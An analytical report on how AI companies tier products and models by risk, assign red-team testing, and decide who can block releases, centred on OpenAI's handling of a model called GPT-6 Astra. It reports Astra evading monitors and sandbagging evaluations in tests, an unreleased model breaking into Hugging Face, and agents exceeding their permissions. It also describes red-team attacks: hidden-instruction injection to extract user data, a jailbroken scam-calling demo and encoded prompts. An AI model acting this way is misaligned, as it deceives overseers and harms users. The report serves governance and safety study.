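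The Secretariat built its tool to assess administrative decisions, where bad data and unfair procedure are common causes of harm, not to find products for a red team. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the Secretariat sets each question's points by judging its importance relative to the others, and has adjusted the points over the years. Kaye also warns that people can read more into such scores than the scores can support. But because Canada publishes its weights, critics can show exactly where they go wrong, whereas a company's secret score might have the same faults without anyone outside noticing.

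Triggers fail in the opposite direction, by sending too many harmless products to review. If each trigger wrongly catches 5% of harmless products, independently of the others, three triggers would catch 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and ten would catch 40%. With 2,500 releases a year, nearly all of them harmless, three triggers would cause about 360 needless reviews and ten would cause about 1,000. A company that adds a trigger after every incident will eventually overload its specialists, who may then start to skim.

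Even so, a trigger seems the better way to decide which products a specialist sees. The specialist can send back a harmless product that was flagged by mistake, but nobody opens the file on a dangerous product whose point total was too low. Points would be more useful afterwards, for deciding which flagged products the red team should test first. A company could also combine the two by giving certain answers a minimum tier that no total can lower. The arithmetic here can't show how often real triage makes either mistake, so that would have to be measured.

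### The EU's high-risk list

Under the EU's AI Act, the use of a system can trigger legal duties. One of the Act's annexes lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system with a listed use counts as high-risk, although the Act exempts some systems. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body.

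Ahead of those dates, Microsoft is working to combine the high-risk categories of different laws into one internal definition of elevated risk. It uses Sensitive Use review as an early sign that a product may fall into one of those categories. The areas it names include healthcare, law enforcement, biometric identification and mental health. Mental health isn't one of the Act's eight areas, so the internal definition is wider than the European list and could put a product in a higher tier in countries that have no such law.

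Under the draft guidelines, human involvement also has no effect on whether a system is high-risk because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, it doesn't change the system's purpose or area. The law requires human involvement for high-risk systems. An employer could not take a recruitment tool off the list by having a manager approve each rejection. Canada's discount, by contrast, lowers a system's level for having safeguards, and the refund agent dropped a tier because its form mentioned a supervisor. The European approach is safer for triage, since reviewers can examine a safeguard only if the product reaches them.

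### Assistants with no particular use

Products that people use for many purposes are hard to sort by use. People ask over 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing and the general Copilot assistant. Nearly one in five health conversations in Copilot involves someone assessing their own symptoms. The user with calf pain can skip Copilot Health and ask the general assistant, for which no product team has declared a medical purpose.

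A reviewer can classify the general assistant by its foreseeable uses or by its intended purpose, but neither works well. Microsoft says foreseeable uses count. By that standard, the assistant and every update to it meet all three triggers, so the tier is always high and doesn't help a red team decide where to start. If only the intended purpose counts, "help with everyday tasks" meets none of the triggers.

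European law relies on the intended purpose but makes it harder for the company to choose a convenient one. Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, according to the law firm Freshfields. Instructions, technical documents and promotional material count as evidence of what the system is for. ADVANT Nctm, another law firm, also stresses that classification depends on how the provider presents the system on the market. An advertisement that showed Cowork shortlisting job applicants could therefore change how the law classifies it.

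The draft, as quoted by the compliance company Enzai, also counts agents as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A provider couldn't avoid the employment category by having one agent read applications and another rank them. This rule helps classify agents that someone assembled for a purpose, but not an assistant whose users choose the purpose.

Microsoft has begun to sort some of these products by the kind of conversation they allow. Its new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation across sessions, regardless of topic. It requires measures against human-like behaviour and emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. The policy would cover a lonely teenager who talks to a homework assistant every night, a case that a list of uses could easily miss, but it would do less for the user with calf pain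 who asks only one question.

Usage data could help reviewers sort general-purpose products. If a company knows that a fifth of its assistant's health conversations concern symptoms, it can have testers try symptom questions first, even though medicine doesn't appear on the intake form. But this data is available only after release, so before launch reviewers have to rely more on what the underlying model can do.

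## Sorting models by what they can do

OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra runs in a chatbot, a coding tool and software that other companies build. If reviewers assessed each product separately, they would have to ask each product team whether a user could get help with a biological weapon, and each team would truthfully answer that its product is for something else. OpenAI therefore assigns a tier to the model itself, and that tier applies to every product built on the model.

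Sorting models by what they can do works only if most of the danger comes from the model and tests can find it. OpenAI has published enough about Astra to check both assumptions.

### How OpenAI assigns a tier

The current rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision in August. The company judged Astra by the existing thresholds in September and does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

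The framework covers a release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risk. (A Safeguards Report sets out the protections against a particular danger and how well they work.) OpenAI gives four examples of what it covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- any agent, even one for internal use only, that substantially extends what AI can do;
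- any major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, if the old reports no longer fit;
- a small update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that proves unexpectedly more capable.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, not achievable with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three categories of capability currently qualify, and each has two thresholds.

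| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete all the engineering for a threat without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
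| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

These thresholds describe what somebody could achieve in the world, which no quick test can measure directly, so OpenAI runs automated tests of related skills. For each test, it chooses in advance a score, called an indicative threshold, at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. They still treat the result as a minimum, since people may later find better ways to use the model. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a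 laboratory study or an outside evaluation. At this stage, human experts mainly check the automated results.

The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much judgement it still takes to interpret the scores. OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge for the High threshold.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
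|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two thresholds on its raw scores and three if refusals count as correct. OpenAI counts them as correct, which is sensible because Astra might have been able to answer the questions it refused. As a precaution, the company treats the model as High, though it suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative.

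The tests for Critical biology are harder to interpret. In one, the model predicts how well altered versions of a virus will package themselves. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the indicative threshold of 0.600. Nobody has shown that this threshold separates models that would enable an expert to design a new pathogen from those that would not. Astra also fell short on the other three tests. OpenAI concedes that the thresholds for those three were difficult to choose, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

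Setting the threshold in advance still makes a bad result harder to explain away, at least until the company replaces the test. OpenAI retired two older Critical biology tests in the same document. One was flawed because a variable name had let early versions of the model infer that each problem had a single right answer. Astra scored far below the threshold on both tests, so retiring them did not keep it out of a higher tier.

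A High rating requires OpenAI to tighten its security. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, it must also guard against the model causing harm on its own. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI must halt further work on the model until it has specified which safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

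How strict this is depends on the word "sufficiently". When the second version came out, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it clearer than the first but objected that it says little about how sure the company must be that a safeguard works, and so doesn't commit OpenAI to much. That objection still seems right, because staff are supposed to choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard case by case, and the public framework contains no pass marks. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

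### How Astra reached the Critical tier

OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a High rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that the model could find flaws and build parts of an attack, but in testing it couldn't carry out an attack from start to finish on its own.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave an early warning about Astra, a model still in development. After a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so staff isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its files, and paused any internal work with it that did not meet the new rules. They also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI has treated other models the same way when it could not rule out that they had reached a threshold.

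More evidence followed over the next three weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model receives details of a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to exploit it. Astra may have learned about these flaws in training, which makes the score weaker evidence of its ability. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. Astra's success rate on this test was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in the same family. During the test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

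The most persuasive evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built an attack that escaped a widely used browser and ran commands on the computer running it. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, which Astra adapted its attack to overcome in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

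Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. On a strict reading, the published evidence doesn't quite establish this, because the definition requires exploits for many hardened critical systems and OpenAI has described exploits for one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results also suggest that the model still couldn't break into the best-protected targets, at least in its tests. Even so, OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher tier. A model that can break a current browser without help is much closer to the Critical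 definition than to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the tests show only the minimum it can do.

The safeguards covered both people using Astra to attack others and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of such attempts in cybersecurity, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited advanced cybersecurity work to approved users and added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

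In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, which could place a model in too low a tier. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. In the 2025 framework, it had said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It announced the update in time but apparently did not finish it, so it released a Critical model under a framework that has no Critical standard. The company had held back some training while it wrote new safety requirements, and it may regard those as the missing standard. Outsiders can see which safeguards OpenAI chose but have no earlier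 public standard to compare them with.

### When a model must be tested again

OpenAI decides which models to cover by forecasting whether they have a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold. Other developers have used more mechanical rules. Microsoft tests a model more deeply if it scores high on benchmarks of general ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold since the last fully assessed model, or when six months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have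 since revised their policies.

A time limit is useful for models that change often. If a company makes ten updates and judges each too small to test, the combined change may still be large, and a time limit eventually forces someone to check. OpenAI's framework has no fixed interval for retesting a model. It covers a small update if the capability gain is unexpectedly large, but staff can't discover such a gain without running at least some tests.

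If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that stayed below High, the framework ordinarily requires no further safety measures for the new version unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. This is reasonable for compression, which seldom adds capabilities. Fine-tuning is riskier because its purpose is often to add a skill.

OpenAI used a similar shortcut for GPT-6 Luna, which it added to the family in September. Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High biology test, so OpenAI didn't run the Critical ones. Skipping them saved effort and was probably safe. But GPT-6 Sol slightly outscored the generally stronger Astra on two of the four Critical biology tests, so a model's overall rank does not reliably predict its result on a particular test. The differences were small enough to be chance, and all the scores were below the thresholds.

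Forecasts of capability can also go badly wrong. During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Someone still has to judge whether a model is as capable as Sol, but that threshold is well below Critical, so a moderate underestimate should matter less.

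### Dangers that a capability tier leaves out

The five criteria exclude many harms that a product review would consider. Persuasion was a category in the first version of the framework, but OpenAI removed it in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Emotional dependence, which builds slowly, also fits the criteria poorly. So does the flattery that a 2025 update brought to GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI does test for some of these problems, but the results don't affect a model's tier. Astra's evaluations, for example, included emotional reliance and eating disorders among users under 18.

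New laws have made OpenAI consider a wider range of harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which is separate from Microsoft's framework of the same name, explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law. It covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Yet its top two tiers for cybersecurity use almost the same wording as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. The document would therefore cover a model that could help to kill 60 people but falls short of High, even though the model would not reach either of those tiers.

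This second framework also includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and prefers to rely mainly on monitoring after release. There is a good argument for this, since the damage from an influence campaign depends heavily on who runs it and how many people it reaches, and a test before launch can't show either. The drawback is that without a manipulation threshold, no test score would automatically delay a model's release, however persuasive the model is.

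Tools and permissions can change a product's risk while its model stays the same. For users with ordinary access, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack. It completes 92% for approved users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems, even though both groups use a model with the same Critical rating.

OpenAI's framework partly allows for such changes, because it covers significant new features that make an old report out of date. The company applied this provision to dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September. A dot runs on Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, and can work through email and Slack for long periods. OpenAI carried over Astra's ratings of High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity and reported no new tests of those capabilities, but it tested the agents' behaviour and wrote a new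 Safeguards Report. In one exercise, dots received 16,600 malicious emails mixed with harmless ones, and OpenAI recorded no successful attacks.

In another test, a dot worked through a series of related tasks while its permissions changed repeatedly, often without notice. With five tasks between the first and the last, the dot went moderately beyond its permissions in 8.6% of runs, for instance by carrying information from one task into another. With ten, the rate was 19.7%. None of the breaches was severe, but an agent that works for weeks will handle far more than ten tasks. Astra's cybersecurity rating could not have revealed this problem. Every product built on Astra has the same rating, so a red team can't use it to decide whether to test a dot before a chatbot.

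## From risk tier to adversarial test: escalation, assignment and the power to block

A product's risk tier determines how much testing it needs, but not who tests it or what happens if it fails. At the large AI companies, the team that built the product often does much of the testing itself, using automated tools. A central red team tests a small selection of products, and outside testers help with some of the most dangerous ones. It is less clear who can stop a release. At OpenAI, whose published rules are unusually detailed, the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision.

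### Four kinds of testing

Product teams do the routine work. Microsoft gives them simplified guidance for baseline evaluations and further steps for products with elevated risks. A team knows its product better than outsiders do. The developers of the refund agent, for example, would know whether the payment system treats forty small refunds as unrelated transactions. But product teams also want to launch, and they are likely to try attacks they have already defended against.

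Microsoft's account of MAI-Image-1, a text-to-image model, shows how thorough a team's own testing can be. The team first attacked the model with every outside filter switched off, to see the worst it could produce. It then switched on the filters for prompts and pictures, ran an internal set of adversarial prompts, added detectors for cases that looked doubtful, and tested the result on a public benchmarking platform. In a last round of tests on child safety, the team found that the model could draw children even when the prompt didn't explicitly ask for them, for instance when it mentioned people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

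For the next version, MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 pictures by hand and rated the risk as low. They found very few that might be harmful, and those were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The pictures came from private benchmarking, so they are probably better evidence about ordinary use than about a determined attacker. Even in ordinary use, a kind of failure that never appears in 2,000 independent pictures could occur as often as once in 670 pictures, at 95% confidence.

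Automated suites can send a product far more attacks than a person could type. In a common design, one model writes the attacks, the product answers, and another model judges whether each answer is harmful. Microsoft has built a central system that starts from a written definition of a risk, generates questions to test for it, labels the answers and calculates a score, while policy and subject experts check the work. A team can rerun a suite after every update. For the refund agent, a suite could try ten thousand versions of the claim that a supervisor has already agreed to the refund.

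The judging model is the weak point. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays out in 10 of those 10,000 conversations, and the judge catches all 10 but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 210 alarms, about 200 of them false. Microsoft's own researchers found significant gaps in the validity of common red-teaming metrics and of AI judges, which can lead to unreliable conclusions about whether a system is safe.

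Central red teams are better at attacks that combine several weaknesses. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, Microsoft's testers wrote prompts in languages with little training data to discover the names of a system's internal functions. They then planted hidden instructions that made the system write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private user data. A test suite that scores one answer at a time would probably have missed this, because each answer could look harmless on its own.

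The red team also explores harms for which nobody has written a test. To find out whether a language model could run scams, testers persuaded it that no one would get hurt, gave it a list of persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced a working demonstration of an automated scam caller. When the team finds a new kind of harm, it helps define the harm and build ways to measure it. Automated test suites can then check for that harm in products the red team never sees.

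Companies bring in outsiders mainly for knowledge their own staff lack. In the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with another eight firms and government research institutes on high-severity risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, whose evaluators can include people with national security expertise. Its new network of outside testers started with 18 universities on six continents.

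Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They had access for several months to versions of the model at different stages of training and safeguard development. A product team with a launch date could hardly arrange testing on that scale for each new feature.

Outsiders are also more independent than employees, but not fully independent, because the company usually chooses them and controls what they can see. It can also decide not to use them. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In its framework for complying with Californian and European law, OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek outside input. The security company Irregular did test Astra, but neither document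 guarantees an outside test for any tier, even Critical.

### Which products the specialists take

Microsoft has two published standards for central testing. Its central evaluation teams cover "high-impact" technologies and uses, including generative AI, the more capable general-purpose models and Sensitive Uses. Its AI Red Team covers a narrower set, "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios". A Sensitive Use therefore qualifies for central evaluation, but that evaluation might be automated measurement with no human attacker.

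Even among the products that Microsoft considers most sensitive, most seem to launch without a red-team operation of their own. If all of the red team's 100 or so operations in 2025 had gone to Sensitive Uses cases and covered 1.25 products each, the ratio in its older figures, they would have reached about 28% of a year's 450 cases. This estimate is rough, and the true share is probably lower because some operations test models rather than products. Many of the products without their own operation may run on models or platforms that the team has already attacked.

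Timing also affects whether a product team gets the red team's attention. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme to examine new capabilities, such as memory and agents that operate a computer, before the company has a formal policy on them. The first products with such a capability are natural candidates for red-team testing.

Microsoft set up the team in 2018, mainly to look for traditional security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of machine learning. In 2021 it still concentrated on application security. Its later operations increasingly looked for harmful content too, and after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 they had to cover copilots and plugins as well as the underlying models. The team carried out more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. Microsoft separately counted 67 in 2024 alone, so if both documents count the same way, the team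 probably carried out only two or three dozen from 2021 to 2023.

Once the team has a product, it starts with the harm that could follow and works backwards to how an attacker could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend asking what the system can do and where people will use it. A large model may be able to read instructions disguised in an encoding such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. A small model may not understand the encoding, so testing it with disguised instructions would waste time. Greater ability can also make a model more vulnerable. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models generally followed instructions better, which may have made them easier to manipulate.

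A tester who starts by asking how someone could steal money through the refund agent would look first at the payment tool and its limits. If the tester starts from a list of favourite tricks instead, they might spend the week getting the agent to swear.

How hard testers should try depends on which attackers they are imitating. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, its evaluators should try training it further, because an attacker could do that too. OpenAI suggests measuring safeguards by how much testers achieve for the resources they spend, for example by counting how many accounts they can open before the company notices. This measure is an illustration in OpenAI's framework, not a requirement. It would still improve most published results, because readers can't tell from "the agent resisted our attacks" whether the testers spent an hour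 or a month.

Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, on text, images, audio, video and agents, according to The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. That is nearly seven a week, against about two a week for Microsoft's red team. The comparison means little unless a Google "exercise" involves about as much work as a Microsoft "operation", and neither term has a common definition.

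### What sends a case upwards

The table shows when Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules send a case to more senior or more specialised people, and which decisions the companies leave to judgement.

| Reason | Published rule | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Microsoft sends Sensitive Uses to specialists; OpenAI sends results for every covered model to its Safety Advisory Group | What counts as a "significant" injury or a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold |
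| Failed tests | OpenAI sets the scores that suggest danger in advance | Whether a bad score means that the model has the dangerous ability |
| Unresolved risk | OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | What level is acceptable |
| Novelty | Microsoft's red team takes novel, high-impact cases | Whether a product is novel |
| Disagreement | OpenAI's advisory group settles doubts about which models the framework covers | Disputes between testers and a product team |
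| Executive request | Not among Microsoft's Sensitive Use triggers or the escalation rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Whether and when an executive asks |

OpenAI's rule on test results is the strongest of these because it applies whether or not anyone is worried. Staff send the Safety Advisory Group a report of the results for every covered model, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. A tester who thinks a high score is a fluke can argue the point but can't withhold the score.

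IBM relies more on one person noticing a problem. According to IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, each business unit has "focal points", representatives who are the first contact for ethical concerns. When someone identifies an issue, the focal point starts an assessment and can deal with it if the risk is low. Higher-risk cases get a formal risk assessment and go to the company's AI Ethics Board. A focal point who knows the business may spot a danger that a questionnaire would miss, but if they underestimate a case, the board may never hear of it. IBM acknowledges that much of its AI governance depends on these people.

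Of the escalation triggers missing from the published rules, disagreement between the tester and the product team is the most useful. Suppose a red teamer finds that the refund agent pays anyone who claims to be a supervisor. The product team adds a warning to the agent's instructions and considers the matter closed, but the tester thinks the warning will fail within a week. A senior reviewer should see a case like this, but it might not meet any trigger based on severity, because the sums are small. A company could allow either side to escalate and require the product team to wait for an answer. Some companies probably do this informally.

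Staff have other ways to object. Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern about a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company applies it, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy and process to cover concerns about AI. These channels are useful when someone breaks a rule, but a tester with an ordinary technical disagreement may be reluctant to use a procedure designed for reporting misconduct.

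Few reviewers would refuse an executive's request to review a case, so executives don't need a rule that lets them ask. It matters more whether they can also keep a case away from reviewers, as executives at OpenAI can.

### Who decides at five companies

Microsoft spreads responsibility over several levels. "Champions" in the product groups help colleagues apply the company's standard day to day, and leaders in each division put policy changes into practice. The Office of Responsible AI works with product teams on Sensitive Uses. Corporate vice presidents from across the business sit on the Responsible AI Council. The company's responsible AI leaders keep a committee of the board of directors informed.

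For an individual release, assessment teams look at the test results, and for the image models they did so at every release checkpoint. The Office of Responsible AI can add requirements to a Sensitive Use, and Microsoft has turned some uses down. It is unclear from Microsoft's description of these levels what would happen if a vice president wanted to launch over the office's objection.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For models offered in the EU, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee the most serious risks.

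The committee may also have a stronger power. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee has "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The Preparedness Framework, published two months later, mentions review by the committee and reversal by the board but not this power to delay. The two accounts are compatible, but the power to delay matters in practice because it applies before release, when a reversal might come after millions of people have started using the model.

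Google reviews models separately from the products built on them. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) announced the company's latest progress report in February. In that report, Google (2026) explains that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Applications, which are far more numerous, go through launch software, central reviews by risk experts, and forums for particular kinds of application. Since the DeepMind forum approves releases, it can presumably also refuse them. Google describes application launches only as "reviewed", so the powers of those forums are less clear.

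DeepMind also has safety councils for the most dangerous capabilities. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reached a warning level for such a capability, a body such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council had to approve the response plan. Google's newer AGI Futures Council is made up of senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. According to Google, it advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks, so it does not decide whether a model can launch.

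IBM's chain is shorter. The focal points sit below the AI Ethics Board, which reviews and decides on policies, research, products and services. IBM says a Policy Advisory Committee of senior leaders oversees the board and helps set how much risk the company will tolerate. IBM (2024) lists the assessment of individual uses among the board's main activities, and people from different parts of the company take part and add safeguards. Because this process deals with the ethics of a proposed use, it is good for deciding whether a client should have a system at all, but a discussion among experts can't reveal whether a stranger could trick the system into leaking data.

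Meta has gone furthest in leaving the decision to the product team and software. When human reviewers had to approve almost every feature, they effectively had a veto. Under the questionnaire process that Allyn and Bond described, reviewers see far fewer features, though they can presumably still object to the ones they see.

| Company | Who refers | Who tests | Who decides | Who can block | Refusals made public |
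|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Product team, through its intake answers | Product team; central teams for high-impact cases; outside firms and institutes for some | Assessment teams, with the Office of Responsible AI for Sensitive Uses | The company can refuse a use; final authority in a dispute is unclear | A few individual cases, but no count |
| OpenAI | Staff report on every covered model | Internal teams; outside experts at the company's discretion | Chief executive or designee, on the advisory group's recommendation | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse, and its committee can delay | The pause in some work on Astra; no count known |
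| Google | Launch process for applications; model teams for models | Content Adversarial Red Team, among others | DeepMind's Launch Review for models; expert reviews and forums for applications | Launch Review for models; less clear for applications | No count known |
| IBM | Focal point in the business unit | Focal point assesses risk; attackers not specified | Focal point for low-risk cases; AI Ethics Board for others | Presumably the AI Ethics Board | No count known |
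| Meta | Product team, by questionnaire | Product team checks its own compliance; route to a red team is unclear | Software in most cases; people in some | Human reviewers, in the cases they receive | No count known |

The last column has the least information. None of the five appears to publish a regular count of the products it refuses, delays or approves with conditions. A low number of refusals would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that reviewers approve everything or that teams fix their products before seeking approval. The number of times an executive overruled a reviewer would be more informative, but companies have little reason to disclose it.

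### Advice without a veto

OpenAI's advisory group has limited independence from the company's leadership, which appoints its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can choose to renew. If they disagree, the chair decides for the group. OpenAI also asks the group to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the risk. Leadership can make decisions without the group's participation because, under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster".

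These rules give a chief executive several ways to avoid unwelcome advice, most of which don't require overruling anyone. For example, the chief executive could decline to reappoint a member for the next year if that member objects too often. OpenAI's rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk doesn't prevent this, because the same leadership decides how much risk is acceptable.

There is still a good case for leaving the decision with an executive. Somebody has to compare the danger of a release with its benefits, and a safety group sees mainly the danger. Giving the decision to one named person also makes it clear who is to blame, whereas a committee with a veto can let executives say that the experts approved it. A veto can also weaken the committee, because executives who fear it may appoint more agreeable members, or product teams may describe their work so that it never reaches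 the committee. Sometimes a company must act before a committee can meet, and OpenAI's rule against filibusters would let its leadership stop a dangerous project without waiting for advice.

Some simple arithmetic helps to show when a veto would be worth having. Let q be the probability that the advisers' objection is correct, H the cost of releasing a product that turns out to be dangerous, and D the cost of delaying one that turns out to be safe. Overruling the advisers makes sense only if the expected harm, qH, is less than the expected cost of needless delay, (1 − q)D. That is the same as

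q < D / (D + H)

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as the delay, an executive should overrule an objection only when it has less than about a 5% chance of being right. If the executive counts only a tenth of the harm, because most of it would fall on strangers, that limit rises to 33%. A reviewer can have the opposite bias: one who would take the blame for a disaster, and who counts only a tenth of the loss from delay, would insist on blocking a product until the chance of danger fell below 0.5%.

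With these invented numbers, the executive's bias does much more damage. The executive's worst mistake adds an expected loss of about six times D compared with the right decision. The reviewer's worst mistake adds less than D, because blocking a safe product loses at most the value of releasing it on time. When H and D are equal, the two biases do equal damage. The argument for a veto is therefore strong for a model that might help somebody attack a power grid, but weak for a chatbot that might embarrass the company that owns it.

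D is not always small, though. Astra can help people defend computer systems as well as attack them, and delaying it would leave some flaws unrepaired for longer. If executives regularly see such benefits more clearly than reviewers do, a veto would cause more harm than calculated. A veto also cannot stop a product that never comes before the board, which was a problem for the Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly.

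OpenAI has shown with Astra that it can hold back its own work. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns*, reported the slowdown, and Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reported a pause in some frontier training. These actions are better evidence than a written policy, but they don't show what happens when the advisers want to stop and the leadership does not, because no such disagreement over Astra has become public.

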